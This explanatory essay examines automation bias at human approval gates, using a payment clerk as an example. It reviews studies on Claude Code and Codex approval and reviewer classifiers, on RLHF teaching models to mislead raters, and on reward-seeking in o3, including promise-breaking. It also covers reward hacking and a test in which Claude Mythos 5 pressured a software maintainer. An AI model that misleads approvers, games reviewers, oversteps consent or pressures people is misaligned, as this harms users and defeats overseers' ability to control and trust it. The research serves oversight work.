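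Skitka tested these remedies on 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. The second member of each pair also had to watch the screen and solve multiplication problems, which simulated a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made as many errors as the students who worked alone. Telling students that they must check every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen.

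Explaining the bias had some effect. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events as the other students. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training therefore seems slightly too strong for errors of commission, though even the students who learned about the bias followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

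A study of two people sharing a screen is a weak test of a rule that requires two separate approvals. The physicians in Nolla's pilot review each prescription independently, so neither can assume the other has spotted something on a shared screen.

The evidence on accountability is also mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional airline pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance didn't significantly change it. Those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Romeo and Conti report a study of hiring decisions in which telling people that the AI might err made them check more, while stressing their responsibility did not. An employer who threatens to blame the clerk may therefore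 get little extra scrutiny.

The pilots also sometimes remembered seeing evidence that they had expected but that wasn't there. A regulator who interviews a clerk about how she decided could hear an honest description of checks that never happened.

Knowledge of the job looks more promising as a protection against automation bias than knowledge of the bias itself. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds. Those with better diagnostic skill or specific training in wound care were less likely to accept wrong AI advice. In another study, non-experts who were given some knowledge of the subject relied less on the AI's wrong predictions. Experience doesn't make anyone immune, as the very experienced radiologists showed. A clerk may also lose the protection it gives if she stops preparing payments herself.

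Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests one cause and one cure. People may miss a problem for several reasons, and training or new procedures won't address all of them. The experiments mostly support this. For example, showing evidence side by side may help a clerk who doesn't look at it, but a clerk who looks and doesn't understand it needs to learn more about invoices.

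### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If people don't think for themselves once they have the machine's answer, a designer can hold the answer back. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) called such designs cognitive forcing functions. They tested three, in which people saw the AI's recommendation only on request, only after a wait, or only after making their own decision, which they could then revise. They compared these with having no AI and with two ordinary designs, one that showed the recommendation with an explanation and one that showed it with a measure of uncertainty.

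Romeo and Conti report that when the AI was right, people did about equally well with the forcing designs and the ordinary ones. When it was wrong, people with the forcing designs followed it significantly less often. But they found these designs more demanding, and trusted and liked them less. If the invoice company chose a screen based on its clerks' preferences, it might well pick one that leaves them more likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

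Later experiments on having people decide before they see the AI's answer have given mixed results. One found that people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In a study of medical diagnosis, showing the AI's answer first improved overall accuracy but made wrong answers more influential. When the doctors decided first, some clung to their own diagnosis after the AI disagreed, and others started trusting the AI too much after it agreed with them.

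Whether to withhold the agent's recommendation until the clerk has decided depends on which mistakes do the most harm. If the agent is usually right and a mistake is easy to fix, showing its recommendation first could give better results on average. For a large payment that nobody can recover, the company should care more about the rare wrong recommendation. The software could show the clerk the invoice, the contract and the supplier's payment history, record her decision to pay or refuse, and only then show her the agent's summary.

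A clerk would need enough time to make her own decision before seeing the AI's answer. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to study a problem before seeing the AI's answer, and the AI's answer influenced them more when they had less time to make the final decision. With 240 requests a day and two minutes for each, a clerk might enter "pay" every time just to reach the next screen. Her first decision would then be another participation signal, showing only that she took part.

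Explanations are easier for a company to add, but they have helped less. In one study of mammography, maps that highlighted suspicious areas helped radiologists only when the AI was right, and tended to cause over-diagnosis when it was wrong. Complex explanations added to people's mental workload, very simple ones made them especially vulnerable to wrong advice, and offering several types didn't significantly help them detect errors. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. This is a problem for Schulman's leash, which relies on the AI's explanations, though his quiz would at least make the approver work with them.

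### Planting errors to test the reviewer

The company can test whether its own clerk still judges by deliberately sending her some bad invoices. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and recording whether the screener reports it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues mention a proposal for similar "reliance drills" to monitor over-reliance on AI.

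When bad requests are rare, the worse reviewer can have the higher accuracy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are bad. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. A reviewer who catches nine of the ten but wrongly refuses about 1% of the good requests is right about 98.9% of the time.

| | Approves everything | Reads carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests stopped, out of 10 | 0 | 9 |
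| Good requests refused, out of 990 | 0 | 10 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 990 | 989 |

The reviewer who never reads is right 99% of the time, slightly more often than the reviewer who does. The company also can't fill in the top row from its own records, because some bad payments haven't been discovered yet.

Now suppose the company plants 20 more bad requests, and one reviewer catches 18 of them while another catches two. At the usual 95% confidence level, catching 18 implies a true catch rate between 68% and 99%, and catching two implies a rate between 1% and 32%. Twenty planted errors are therefore enough to tell these two reviewers apart, but not to reliably distinguish someone who catches 18 from someone who catches 14, whose true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. That would take a couple of hundred planted errors, and at three minutes each, a reviewer would spend ten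 hours reading them.

Planting errors may also inflate the clerk's score. With 20 planted errors, the share of bad requests in the queue rises from 1% to almost 3%, and finding errors more often may make her pay closer attention than she would when nobody is testing her. If the company never stops the tests, the extra attention becomes a benefit, but it is unclear whether it would last. People in the 1993 flight simulation stayed more alert when the automation's reliability kept changing, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists exposure to automation failures among the remedies that have had little success.

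If software decides which requests the clerk sees, the company should plant its errors before the software sorts the requests. Suppose the company plants 40 errors, and the software sends 20 to the clerk and lets the other 20 through. If she catches 18, she has caught 90% of the errors she saw, but the gate as a whole has stopped only 45%. If she approves a planted payment, the company has to cancel it before the money goes out.

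Auditors can only plant errors they have thought of. Suppose every planted invoice has a changed account number. The clerk will learn to check account numbers and, perhaps without realising it, nothing else. If six of the ten real bad requests involve a changed account and four are bills for goods that never arrived, she could catch 90% of the planted errors but only about five of the ten real ones. Auditors can add each new kind of fraud to the test when they discover it, but by then the company has usually paid at least one invoice of that kind.

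## Do AI systems act on the people who must approve? Evidence from agents and training

Like the invoice clerk, programmers who use AI coding agents receive approval requests, and the companies that make the agents can count how often users approve. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97% and announces that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

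Many users had already arranged to get fewer approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. About half of command-line Claude Code users had written a standing rule that let some commands through, and the rule often covered nearly everything. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI did much the same with its coding agent, Codex. The agents didn't have to do anything to cause this, because the users wanted to get on with their work, like the machine operators who disabled a guard.

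People grant more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and that the share passes 40% by 750 sessions. Prompts were on by default in this period, so part of the rise may only reflect people getting round to changing a setting. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

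The interruptions are limited evidence of oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Danger wasn't among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm. Claude also classified the reasons, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the conversations by hand. The figures suggest that experienced users follow the work, but they don't show how many would notice a harmful command.

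Claude Code also stops on its own to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. The off-switch game predicts this behavior in an agent that is unsure what its user wants. But Anthropic trains Claude to ask, so we can't tell from these figures whether uncertainty alone would produce it. Only 11% of the stops were requests to approve an action, while 35% offered the user a choice between approaches.

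### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate isn't proof of it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 3% deserved a refusal.

By comparison, Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where mistakes can do little damage, and asks permission for the rest. Since April 2026, users have been able to hand those decisions to a second AI agent. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The second agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

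This reviewer approves 99% of the requests it reviews, more than Claude Code's users do, yet it refused 90.3% of the overstepping actions in a set built to test it. A reviewer can evidently approve almost everything and still catch most of the bad requests in a test. The two approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because the two companies' agents send different requests for review.

Planted requests are a better test of whether people read the prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew it was a test but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier, the software that decides in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

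The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, although people who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

The overlap between the two reviewers' refusals matters as much as their scores. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, a gain of about half a percentage point. A careful reviewer would add more, especially if she noticed the kinds of danger that the classifier tends to miss.

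These testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. Somebody about to run a command on her own company's customer database would probably look harder. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the answer, since customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. But its data from real use are consistent with the test results. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

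The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they aren't passive about everything. Plans concern how their own program will work, which they know and care about, and many rejections may only express a preference for another design. The invoice clerk might likewise have firm views about which supplier the company should use but none about the thirtieth account number of the morning. Asking her about the supplier would draw on more of her judgement, but she could agree to the right supplier and still fail to notice that the account number is wrong.

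### A reviewer that never reads the agent's reasons

Unlike the clerk, auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but none of the agent's own explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the classifier would judge the agent's actions, and so that the agent couldn't talk it into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed.

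Anthropic also tested the classifier with the agent's explanations and tool results left in, and it did worse on a set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped. This is direct evidence that more context from the agent can make a reviewer less accurate, although the reviewer here was software. Because the test added both explanations and tool results, the extra length may have caused most of the drop, rather than the agent's arguments. Anthropic suspects that both contributed.

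This is another reason to show the invoice clerk the documents before the agent's summary. Removing the summary altogether, as auto mode does for its classifier, could deprive her of the one fact she needs, such as a dispute that an honest agent found in an old email.

The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

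Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer shouldn't count as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because the request may look harmless.

They also explain that they separated the reviewer from the main agent because training the main agent to finish the user's task creates "pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle to overcome." They watch for attempts to game the reviewer and stop the agent after repeated refusals. Anthropic similarly returns control to the person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Such limits matter because each retry gives a reviewer that misses 17% of bad requests another chance to let one through. If an agent made three equally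 dangerous attempts, and the reviewer's mistakes were unrelated, at least one would get through 43% of the time.

OpenAI infers the pressure on an agent from how developers train it, and its post doesn't report how often Codex tries to game its reviewer. Anthropic's post lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: excessive eagerness to help, an honest mistake, hidden instructions from an attacker, and a goal of its own. Anthropic reported that it wasn't seeing the last of these in practice, but eagerness alone can still give an agent a reason to get past an approval gate.

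### How rewarding approval can reward persuasion

Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This process rewards correctness only to the extent that the people rating the answers can recognise it.

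Suppose the payment agent writes half of its requests in a plain style and half in a reassuring one. The payments are equally good, but the clerk approves 70% of the plain requests and 90% of the reassuring ones. Now suppose each round of training repeats the two styles in proportion to the approvals they won. A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, gives the change in the share of reassuring requests. In its simplest form it is

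change in share = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

Here the trait is 1 for a reassuring request and 0 for a plain one, and the reward is 1 for an approval. The covariance, which measures how much the trait and reward rise together, is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.05. Dividing by the average reward of 0.8 gives 0.0625, so the share of reassuring requests rises from 50% to about 56%. After ten rounds it passes 90%, even though the payments are no better than before and nobody has tried to mislead the clerk.

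A style can spread through training even if it doesn't sway the person who must approve. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small artificial learner rewarded only for the hidden quality of its actions. The researchers gave some actions an extra trait that didn't affect the reward but tended to accompany good actions. The trait became more common during training, but rarer when they made it accompany bad actions instead. They then tested whether the Price equation could also track traits in small language models.

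An invoice agent might pick up a bad habit this way. Requests about familiar suppliers tend to be short, and the clerk approves them because she knows the suppliers. Training could strengthen brevity along with everything else those requests have in common, and the agent might then write equally short requests about new accounts, where the clerk needs the detail. The same research identifies a limit. A trait can't spread if it never appears in the learner's actions, even if it would have been highly rewarded, so training can't select a way of winning the clerk over that the agent never tries.

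*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the classic experiment with human evaluators, though its models are now well out of date. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was right. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and about 18 on programming problems. The researchers used a standard form of RLHF and did not set out to make the models misleading.

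That is much closer to the clerk's position than a study of chatbots that flatter their users, because the evaluators had to catch errors in little time. But they judged finished answers, whereas she decides whether to allow an action. She might be more careful with $24,000 at stake, or less careful by the end of the afternoon.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired approvers' decisions enter training and the agent learns to make requests that are easier to approve. They warn that "the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel." To check whether this happens at an approval gate, they propose that a company record how confident, long or easy to skim the agent's requests are, and see whether these qualities change as the approver shows signs of fatigue. If requests become more confident or easier to skim late in the day, when the approver is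 least likely to read them, the agent may be adapting to her. The company would have to compare requests for similar payments, since the kind of work may also change over the day.

### Models that follow whoever scores them

Developers now also train models on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that must pass tests. The scores then don't depend on a tired human, but a model can still learn to aim for whatever the program rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's work.

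Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that acts to please its grader behaves the same as one that acts to help its user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore created cases where the grader and the users preferred different things. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The choice doesn't affect how the code runs, so there is little reason to choose one style over the other except to please someone.

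The method measures how the code differs between the two copies. If the code uses double quotation marks when the grader supposedly likes them, and single ones when the grader supposedly likes those, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. An earlier version of the method failed because it described only one party's preference at a time. Models that read what the grader liked could infer that users probably liked it too, and so follow the grader's preference in order to be helpful. To check the improved version, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a particular party, and the method identified the right party each time on a set of short programming tasks.

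They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run for capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the results changed relatively little over the run. So the training doesn't seem to have just made the model more responsive to whatever it read.

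A second experiment tested honesty instead of something harmless like quotation marks. The model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so, depending on which documents it had read.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Broke the promise 40% of the time | 24% |
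| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the early version, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high when the grader supposedly wanted the task finished. In the late version, they were nearly 70 times as high. The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it had read any documents, so the documents about finishing the task did little to raise that rate. Documents about a grader who valued honesty had a larger effect, making the model keep its word. The honesty of a model like this may depend on what it expects to be rewarded for, which could help a developer whose grader rewards honesty but would be a serious problem for one whose grader doesn't.

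Unlike these versions of o3, the one OpenAI released had safety training. The upward trend was stronger in some coding tests than in others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They couldn't rule out that something in the documents favoured one party for an unrelated reason. Some models recognised such set-ups as tests and reasoned about which answer the testers wanted. This could make a reward-seeking model look loyal to its users.

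The grader in these experiments was also an automated program. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that checks a deployed model as a grader, and by that definition the invoice clerk would be one too. But they didn't test whether a model treats a human approver the way it treats the program that scored it. It might if approvals fed into its training, but otherwise it may treat her as just another part of the task.

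*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a course project by a forum writer using the name vigji, applied the same method to Olmo 3 and did not reproduce the finding. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. One course project is not enough to reject the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking. Langlois and Everitt's small experiments had also found that the effect of an interfering supervisor depends on the training method.

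Training a model to cheat seems to have a much larger effect. When Højmark and colleagues applied their method to gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, its behaviour shifted by an average of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour. A copy trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points. If a company's training rewards a payment agent for splitting invoices, the agent might also attend more closely to whatever else scores well, although the experiment involved code, not payments.

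### Why such a habit might spread

Whether reward-seeking becomes common depends partly on how varied the training is. Suppose an agent trains on 10,000 payments. If they all come from one company, the agent can do well by learning that company's routines. If they come equally from 100 companies, the agent has only 100 payments from which to learn each company's routines, while a general strategy of working out what the approver wants could help with all 10,000.

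*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking starts out rare but can dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. This means that every time the starting rate drops tenfold, the variety of tasks must be multiplied by roughly the same factor to compensate.

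In December 2026 van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during training. The paper offers these measurements as a shared way to compare and test the verbal arguments that dominate the subject, and reports that the framework held up in experiments with several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

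This prediction is worrying for anyone who wants one agent to serve many companies, because developers will train such an agent on varied work. But the outcome depends on how the model behaves at the start of training as well as on which strategies training favours. Being honest with the approver is also a general strategy, so varied training could spread honesty in the same way if the people and programs that score the work reliably reward it and catch dishonesty.

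But penalising the cheating that an automated monitor detects can teach a model to cheat undetected, just as an agent might learn to split payments in ways the auditors miss. Hu, Ward and colleagues tried a different approach in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026). When the monitor detects cheating, their method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), which they delete after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, the deletion could also remove cheating that the monitor had never detected, while the model still learned its intended task. The developer of a payment agent would still need auditors to find some of the split payments, but perhaps not all.

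### Pressure on a real person

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 put pressure on the maintainer of a real software project, who decides which changes the project accepts. This single case shows that a model can act on a person in this position, but not how often models do. The institute said no harm resulted.

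When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because the models may have become more reluctant to attack anyone or may have behaved better because they recognised a test. Højmark and colleagues faced the same difficulty, which is one reason they taught their models about the grader in training instead of only describing it in the prompt.

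METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of these risks in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of that July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. This is reassuring about the models of mid-2026, but it will become less so as capabilities grow unless safeguards and alignment training improve. The finding is also about catastrophic harm, and an agent needs far less capability to learn which payment summaries a busy clerk approves without opening the invoice.
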